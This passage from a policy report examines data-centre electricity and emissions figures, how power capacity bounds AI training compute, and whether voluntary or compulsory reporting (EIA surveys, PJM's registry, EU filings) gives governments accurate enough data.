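The researchers chose not to use companies' sustainability reports. "We just wanted to find independent numbers," Guidi told WBUR. Their figures avoid the accounting choices in those reports but still depend partly on the companies, because Baxtel gathers some of its data by talking to operators.

The Harvard team's 82 TWh figure can't be compared directly with any one company's electricity total. Alphabet reported 43.6 TWh for 2025, but that covers the whole world and a different twelve months. The team's contract with its data supplier prevents it from releasing site names and locations, so outsiders can't add up Google's share. Company totals also include electricity used outside data centres. Structure Research's *2026 State of Environmental Impact* (2026) had to estimate the data centre portion for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle because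 their reports did not separate it. The adjustment may be small for Google, whose data centres used 97% of Alphabet's electricity in 2025, but larger for Amazon, which also runs many warehouses.

Emissions per unit of electricity are easier to compare.

| Figure | Grams of CO2 per kWh |
|---|---|
| Harvard study, 403 US sites | 314 |
| Alphabet, location-based | 346 |
| Alphabet, market-based | 64 |

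The Harvard result is close to Alphabet's location-based figure, as expected, because both use the average mix of local grids. Alphabet's market-based figure is about a fifth of the Harvard one because it counts the company's clean power purchases. An outside study can show that the location-based number is reasonable, but not whether a company holds the contracts behind the market-based number.

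The study is also out of date. Google reported that its electricity demand rose 37% in 2025, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. If other companies grew at a similar rate, one year's growth would exceed the gap between the study's central and highest estimates. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, as the largest. It has about 1,037 MW of IT power, 26 times the total capacity of the average Harvard site.

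### How much computing 100 MW allows

A reliable estimate of a site's power also limits the computing it could have done. For example, suppose a site runs 100 MW of IT equipment for 90 days, with chips of the H100 generation that each need about 1.4 kW once their share of the server is included:

Chips = 100,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 70,000

Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 35% utilisation over 7.8 million seconds:

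Compute = 70,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8 million ≈ 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This practical limit depends on the assumed utilisation. The same site could reach 3.5 × 10²⁶ at the 65% utilisation that the *Thomson* developers measured, or 5.4 × 10²⁶ at 100%, which no real training run achieves.

Newer chips raise the limit further. The 110,000 GB200 chips at Colossus 2 needed 239 MW of IT power, or 2.17 kW each. A 100 MW site could therefore hold only about 46,000 of them, but each is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* reports 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW at that site today and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in 2028. The table assumes 35% utilisation throughout.

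| Chips | H100-equivalents in 100 MW | Compute in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| H100 generation | 70,000 | 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Google's current mix in Omaha | 84,000 | 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| GB200, as at Colossus 2 | 116,000 | 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Google's projected mix in Omaha, 2028 | 229,000 | 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The same power allows more than three times as much computing in the last row as in the first, so an analyst who knows the megawatts but not the type of chip can set only a loose upper limit on the computing.

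The limit is also far above the legal thresholds. With H100s, a 100 MW site would pass the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP in about five days and California's 10²⁶ in about seven weeks. A site with 5 MW of IT load could pass the EU threshold in 90 days. Epoch AI generally tracks sites that will reach 100 MW or more, so a developer could pass the threshold at a site that isn't in its database. A developer can also spread a run over several sites, and then the limit for any one of them doesn't apply to the run.

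### Training or serving users?

Over 90 days, the 100 MW site uses 216 GWh. With that energy, it might have trained one model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP or twenty models with 10²⁵ FLOP each. It might also have trained no models and answered about 900 billion chatbot queries, at the lowest published estimate of 0.24 watt-hours per query. The annual meter total and the building's appearance from above would be the same in each case.

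In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to use all of the computing capacity at the Colossus 1 data center, according to Epoch AI. The site's estimated IT power was 340 MW both in February, before the deal, and in June, after it. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* records no major changes between the February and June images apart from some solar panels nearby. Outsiders know about the new user because the agreement is public, but similar rental deals are often secret.

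The site's electricity use is a poor guide to the number of operations it performed if it spent its time generating text. In the Olmo 3 records, generating answers took about 60 times as much electricity per operation as pretraining, so a site that mainly served users could have performed a small fraction of the 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A utility with second-by-second readings might be able to guess whether the site was training a model, because the chips in a large training run tend to pause together, which makes the load drop sharply. The utility would have to rule out other causes of the drops, and it would still not know which model the run produced.

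### Which errors outsiders would catch

Satellite images and permits would expose some of the worst entries in the EU database. The hypothetical 2 MW site entered as 2 GW would have nearly twice the IT power of the largest AI data centre on Epoch AI's list, and an image of the building would reveal the error. Outsiders would also catch a company that claimed a gigawatt with 350 MW of cooling, as they did with Musk's announcement. They would catch a developer that reported 10²⁷ FLOP from 90 days on 100 MW of H100s, because the chips could not perform that many operations even at perfect utilisation.

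Outsiders would miss smaller errors. If an operator reports 120 MW of IT load when the true figure is 100 MW, the difference is well within Epoch AI's margin. Reporting a PUE of 1.18 instead of 1.20 changes the total for a site with 100 MW of IT load by 2 MW, which no image could reveal. The difference between a PUE of 1.2 and 1.4 is much larger, but outsiders usually start by assuming one of those values.

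Utilisation is just as hard for outsiders to check. Doubling it doubles the compute from the same chips but may hardly change the site's power draw, since the Olmo 3 chips already drew 93% of their rated power at 31% utilisation. Outsiders also can't tell how a developer divided its chips among the final run, failed experiments and other models. For Olmo 3, development took 82% of the GPU-hours on the cluster, and satellite images would have looked the same whether or not the institute reported those hours.

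Outsiders can't check DeepSeek's figures for V3 either, for the same reason. The 2,048 chips it reported would need about 2.9 MW with their servers, about 3% of the 100 MW at which Epoch AI usually starts to track a site. Sales records might show that the company owned enough chips, but not that it used 2.788 million chip-hours on one model.

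## Is voluntary self-reporting enough for governments?

Satellite images and permits can expose a company that claims three times its real capacity, but not one that overstates its load by a fifth. For more precise figures, governments depend on what companies tell them. They have to decide both whether to require reporting and whether to let companies do their own measuring. A legal duty can make companies report when they otherwise wouldn't, but it doesn't make their measurements or calculations more accurate.

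How much accuracy a government needs depends on what it wants to do with the figures.

| Use | Figure needed | Error it can tolerate | Are companies' own figures good enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the grid | Peak MW, by place and date | About 10% | For sites already running, yes; for planned sites, no |
| Climate accounts | MWh a year, and where the power came from | About 5% | For the MWh, yes, if nearly all large sites report; for the source, only under strict accounting rules |
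| Compute thresholds | FLOP for each model | 30% near the threshold, several-fold far from it | Usually |
| Checking an agreement to limit training | Evidence that no large run is missing | Almost none, even if a party lies | No |

The 30% margin comes from the European Commission's guidelines, and the 5% is the auditors' rule of thumb. The other two entries are rough judgements.

### Planning the grid

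Planners size power lines and transformers for the hour of highest demand, which an annual total doesn't reveal. A site that averages 100 MW may peak at 110 MW or 200 MW, depending on how steadily it runs. Once a site is open, planners can read its peak from the utility's meter, so they need the operator's help mainly with power that the site generates itself. For example, Colossus 1 has turbines for about 198 MW, and planners need to know whether the site would draw on the grid if those turbines failed.

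Developers are almost the only source of power figures for planned sites, and their figures are poor. A 10% error on a 1 GW campus is 100 MW, enough to power about 25,000 Texas homes on a very hot day. Power requests in Texas total more than five times the state's record demand, so they are probably wrong by far more than 10%.

Charging large customers for the capacity they request can make their demand forecasts more accurate, which better metering can't do. Suppose a utility bills each large customer for at least 80% of the capacity it asked for, whether or not the customer uses it. A developer that expects to need 100 MW but asks for 300 MW would then pay for 240 MW, which gives it a good reason to ask for less. Martucci (2026) reports in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* that special tariffs of this general type, and other measures against speculative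 projects, are spreading across the United States. Public opposition to data centres, changing state policies and the way utilities earn their profits complicate these efforts.

Planners also need to know when a project changes. Howland (2026) reported in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* that the US Department of Energy asked in October for "a capability to continuously track whether a project enters into service" or whether its developer delays, shrinks or cancels it. The department wants to charge the cost of new power plants to the customers who caused it. A yearly questionnaire would be too slow to track these changes.

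### Climate accounts

National inventories count emissions at the power station, so a mistake in a data centre's figures changes how much of a country's total people attribute to data centres, but not the total. An operator's annual electricity use is among the most reliable self-reported figures, because an auditor can compare it with the bills.

Sites that don't report create more uncertainty about total energy use than sites that report inaccurately. The 770 sites that filed in the first EU reporting round used about 20 GWh each on average, or 15 TWh together. If the estimated 1,429 sites that didn't file used as much on average, the EU total would be about 44 TWh. If they used half as much, it would be about 30 TWh, and perfect metering at the 770 sites would not narrow that range.

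A company's reported emissions depend on how it accounts for the source of its power. Alphabet's location-based emissions for 2025 were more than five times its market-based emissions, and the same auditor reviewed both. A government that wants comparable accounts has to specify which total it wants or ask for both. That choice matters much more than a 5% error in the meter readings.

### Compute thresholds

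The developer's own records are the best source for training compute, because nobody else has the token counts. Even large errors often don't change whether a model is above or below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. An error of a factor of three, for example, can change this only if the model's true compute is between about 3 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Near the threshold, the choice of counting method can decide which side a model falls on. For a training run three times the size of DeepSeek-V3's, the simple formula would give 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold, while scaling up the higher of DeepSeek's two measured counts would give 1.2 × 10²⁵. This 26% gap is within the permitted margin, so a provider could report the lower number. Providers near the threshold have a reason to do so, since crossing it brings extra duties. The Commission can still classify such a model on its own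 initiative, so self-reporting is good enough for this purpose, provided that the Commission looks closely at models just below the threshold.

### Checking an agreement to limit training

An international agreement that capped the size of training runs would need much stronger evidence than self-reports, because the party with the most to hide would be reporting on itself. Suppose a country has 10 GW of IT load in its data centres and agrees not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. With chips of the H100 generation, it could break the limit in 90 days on a little over 50 MW, about 0.5% of its load. Even an honestly reported national energy total could easily be wrong by 5%, ten times the run's share, so no realistic improvement in energy reporting would expose the run.

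Researchers who study self-reporting generally look for ways to test a declaration against evidence that the declaring party can't easily fake, such as records of chip sales and locations, inspections, meters controlled by someone else, and logs that the hardware protects from tampering. Many of the technical methods are still at the research stage, especially those that would prove what a chip computed without revealing the model.

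Declarations would still be useful, because inspectors need something specific to compare with what they find. If a country declares 40 large sites and a satellite image shows a 41st with cooling for 200 MW, the inspectors have grounds for a visit before they know what the site does.

### The case for voluntary reporting

Voluntary schemes can start quickly. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) launched its three data centre pilots on 25 March 2026 and asked for answers by May. In a letter published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, EIA administrator Tristan Abbey defended voluntary pilots only as a first step, calling them the cheapest and most efficient way to learn which questions would produce good data in a compulsory survey.

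Another reason to delay compulsory reporting is that measurement methods are still unsettled, and a law that sets a formula too early can lock in a bad one. The EU required data centre operators to report data traffic and is now dropping the indicator. Even a bill in the US House of Representatives that would make reporting compulsory would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology to bring together industry, local governments and Native American tribes to develop measurement standards, according to Broadband Breakfast.

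Voluntary schemes also cross borders more easily than laws do. DeepSeek published its GPU-hours for V3 though no American or European law required it to, and the Antalya pledge has signatories from Algeria to South Korea. Such schemes can grow quickly. Seven companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge in March, and the White House list had 327 organisations by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Coalition's Josh Levi Manages a New Political Reality* (2026). But the pledge still has no common reporting format, so adding signatories has not produced more comparable data.

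The Data Center Coalition, the American industry's main trade group, welcomed that pledge. Its president, Josh Levi, objects to laws that "single out the data center industry", a remark he made about a bill on who pays for grid upgrades. The objection is weaker when applied to collecting statistics, because the EIA already surveys energy use in commercial buildings and plans to run its data centre survey as part of that work.

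Trade secrets are a better reason for caution, but mainly about what a government publishes, since a company can report figures confidentially under a compulsory scheme as well as a voluntary one.

### The case for compulsory reporting

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, asked the EIA in March to make data centres and other large electricity users report every year. Their letter, published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, lists what they want:

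- hourly, annual and peak electricity use
- prices paid, and any deposits
- how far a site can reduce its demand when the grid is short of power
- electricity used by AI servers, separately from ordinary cloud computing
- the cost of grid upgrades, and how utilities share it among customers

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to mandate a standard reporting framework that separates training from inference. Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán and Senator Ed Markey, all Democrats, have introduced bills that would require yearly reports on the environmental effects of AI data centres.

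The best argument against relying on voluntary reporting is that the sites that reply may not be representative. Suppose a region has ten equally large data centres, five with a PUE of 1.2 and five with a PUE of 1.6, so the true average is 1.40. If four of the efficient sites reply but only one of the others does, the average of the replies is 1.28. Checking the five replies would not reveal the error, because every one of them could be correct. In its earlier pilot, the EIA heard from only 9 of 50 facilities, so this kind of distortion could have been large.

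When there is no common reporting form, companies choose their own definitions. They can also stop reporting without penalty whenever the numbers look bad. AI21 Labs gave figures for training compute and energy in 2024 but none in 2025, and no government had grounds to object.

A legal duty doesn't work by itself, though. Only about 35% of the EU's estimated data centres filed in the first compulsory round, and at least one campaign group knew of no consequences for the rest. The American bills propose different penalties. Under the Beyer and Barragán bill, the Environmental Protection Agency would first ask an operator that hadn't reported to correct the failure. After six months it could impose a penalty based on the site's size and the length of the delay, but the bill sets no amount. Eugene Vindman's bill, with fines of up to $1 million a day, would also punish incomplete and misleading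 reports, as Edwards notes. A site that draws 100 MW and pays $50 per MWh spends $120,000 a day on electricity, so the maximum fine would be about eight times that.

Fining companies that don't report leads more of them to do so. To make the reports more accurate, a government also has to penalise false ones and check enough reports that companies worry about being caught.

### What happened when the United States tried

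The EIA has already tried a compulsory survey of one kind of computing. According to the Congressional Research Service, eight members of Congress urged the Environmental Protection Agency in 2023 to impose a "mandatory disclosure regime" on cryptocurrency mines, which run warehouses full of specialised computers. In early 2024 the EIA ordered commercial miners to report their electricity use, under an emergency procedure that skips the usual public comment period. An industry group and a mining company sued in Texas, and a federal judge temporarily blocked the survey. The agency then dropped it and agreed to destroy the answers it had received.

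The judge objected to the shortcut, but the court never finally decided whether the agency can make large electricity users answer. Hawley and Warren argue that it can, citing a 1974 law under which businesses engaged in "major energy consumption" must give the administrator the data he requires.

In 2026 the EIA took the slower route and ran its pilots, which covered 196 companies, under a general approval from the White House budget office that allows only voluntary questions. The pilots used online questionnaires in Texas and Washington state, and in-person interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). Abbey promised a second round in at least three more states and expected to finish both rounds by 30 September. He warned that the results would not be official statistics.

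The EIA does not appear to have published any results from its pilots. Voltgrid News found none in late November, so the public doesn't know how many of the 196 companies replied or whether they could answer the questions. The response rate would be the pilots' most useful evidence about voluntary reporting, and the EIA could publish it without identifying any company.

On 27 November the agency proposed the national survey, Form EIA-872, in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The agency estimates that the survey would take its 1,400 or so respondents a total of 12,200 hours a year, at a cost of $1,158,268, or nearly nine hours and about $830 each. A site with 1 MW of IT load running at full power all year would spend about $440,000 on electricity at $50 per MWh, before cooling. The paperwork would therefore cost the smallest respondents about 0.2% of their power bill,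 which makes cost a poor argument against the survey.

According to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the planned US survey of data center electricity use would cover stand-alone buildings, clearly separate parts of buildings, and campuses where several buildings share power and cooling. A US cluster like the one that trained DeepSeek-V3, which needed about 2.9 MW including its servers, would exceed the survey's 1 MW threshold. But a site's annual electricity total would not show that a training run took place there.

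It is not yet certain that companies will have to answer the EIA's data center survey. In April, *Energy Information Administration announces plans for a mandatory data center survey* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, treated the matter as settled. Abbey's letter was more cautious, describing a "current" plan to develop a compulsory survey after evaluating the pilots. The November notice doesn't settle the point, and Voltgrid News found no list of questions in it. A compulsory survey is the more likely outcome, given Abbey's stated plan and the 1974 law. The public can comment until 26 January 2027, and the form then needs the budget office's approval. The EIA intends to run the survey in 2027, and the first national figures would cover 2026.

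How useful the US Energy Information Administration's (EIA) figures are for AI policy will depend on the questions it asks. Colocation landlords don't know what their tenants' machines are doing, so the EIA would have to ask the tenants how much of their electricity went to AI. Tenants that are cloud companies would need to ask their own customers.

### Registers of large electricity users

Congress, federal regulators and grid bodies have added requirements for large computing sites this autumn, and news reports tend to treat them as the same. Only one of these requirements is an active register of individual sites.

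| Measure | What it does | Size threshold | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM's Large Load Registry | Utilities report each large customer | 50 MW | Running since 12 October |
| Revised Form EIA-861 | Adds computing sites to an existing yearly survey of utilities | None reported | Law signed on 3 December |
| Form EIA-872 | Collects energy data for each data centre | 1 MW of IT capacity | Proposed |
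| Reliability standards for computing loads | Set technical rules for connected sites | 50 MW, supplied at 100 kilovolts or more | Proposed |

PJM runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, DC. Its members voted for a voluntary registry that could match large customers with new power plants, but its board rejected the plan in July because it "would not provide sufficient assurance" of covering the region's capacity shortage (Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). The board was concerned about power supply, not the accuracy of volunteers' reports, so its decision is only indirect evidence against voluntary reporting.

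The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power markets, approved the compulsory register on 9 October. It records each site's location, supply of generating capacity and schedule for demand growth, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*, which is close to what a planner needs. Utilities must report this information, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. They can check current demand against their own meters but still rely on what customers tell them about future demand.

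PJM had also wanted to cut power to large customers without their own generation before other customers in a shortage. FERC refused, finding that the plan would intrude on the states' powers and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The register therefore only supplies information for now. That may make it more accurate, since customers at risk of losing power would have had a reason to exaggerate their own generation.

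The White House announced the signing of the new law, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, in *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026). 商傳媒 reports that the law requires the EIA to revise Form EIA-861, the yearly survey in which utilities report their electricity sales. Until now the form has sorted customers only into residential, commercial, industrial and transport, so it has not counted data centres separately from offices and factories.

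Grist's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* compares two figures for Virginia. The 142 Virginia sites in the Harvard study used the equivalent of about 15% of the state's electricity sales, while Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, estimates that data centres bought 28% of the electricity its Virginia subsidiary sold last year. The figures are compatible because the study covered only very large sites and Dominion doesn't supply the whole state, but no federal figure exists to reconcile them. Utility reports would supply one and give the EIA an independent check on what operators report on Form EIA-872.

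Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), a law firm's note on the bill before it passed, found that the bill defined data centres in more than one way. The rules protecting other customers from data centres' costs applied to data centres of 20 MW or more, with sites under common ownership counted together, while a section on transmission prices had no size threshold. The reporting section had its own definition. If the final law kept these differences, totals from different parts of the act may cover different sites.

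The reliability standards come from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes technical rules for the grid. FERC has not yet decided on them, and they are not a register.

### Confidential answers and public totals

The EIA would publish its survey results only as totals, under a 2018 law on confidential statistics. Totals are enough for some important purposes. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's upper estimate of US data centre demand for 2025 is about 50% above its lower one, and a national total based on meter readings would remove most of that uncertainty. Yearly totals by region would also show where demand is growing fastest.

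Totals can't show whether a particular company kept its word under the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which is one reason Hawley and Warren recommended that the EIA make the data public. The 2018 law also stops agencies, including energy regulators, from using survey answers to regulate the companies that gave them. This protection probably makes companies answer more freely, but it also makes the survey useless for enforcement.

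The Texas audit shows that companies are more willing to report to the state than to the public, since 95% of the projects answered the state but only six were willing to publish their answers. The grid operator requires volunteers to publish all their answers or none, and its vice president, Chad Seely, rejected an "à la carte menu", according to KEDT. Letting companies choose would probably bring in more data, but they would pick the answers that flatter them. Texas plans to release the volunteers' answers in January. Courtney Hjaltman, one of the state's utility commissioners, urged projects to join in to show that they are good neighbours before the legislature meets.

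The governor's order and the bills that lawmakers were preparing to restrict the industry probably did more than confidentiality to get Texas so many responses. The EU keeps its filings confidential too, but most of its data centres didn't file.

The EU's planned labels show that a government can publish some information about each data centre without publishing everything. From August 2027, customers should be able to compare the energy and water grades of two named sites, which no American scheme allows. However, the labels change little for the uses in the table at the start of this section, because planners need megawatts and climate accountants need megawatt-hours, and the labels include neither.

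A reasonable compromise would be to publish each large site's annual electricity use after a delay of a year or two. DIGITALEUROPE objects that competitors could work out a site's computing capacity from its electricity use, but this objection is weaker for the largest AI sites because Epoch AI already publishes estimates of their capacity. The annual figure would also show how heavily a site ran, but that information would be less useful to a rival after the delay. Google already publishes yearly water use for 40 named data centre locations. Smaller operators have a stronger case for secrecy because their capacity is not already public, and a government could include their electricity use only in aggregate totals.
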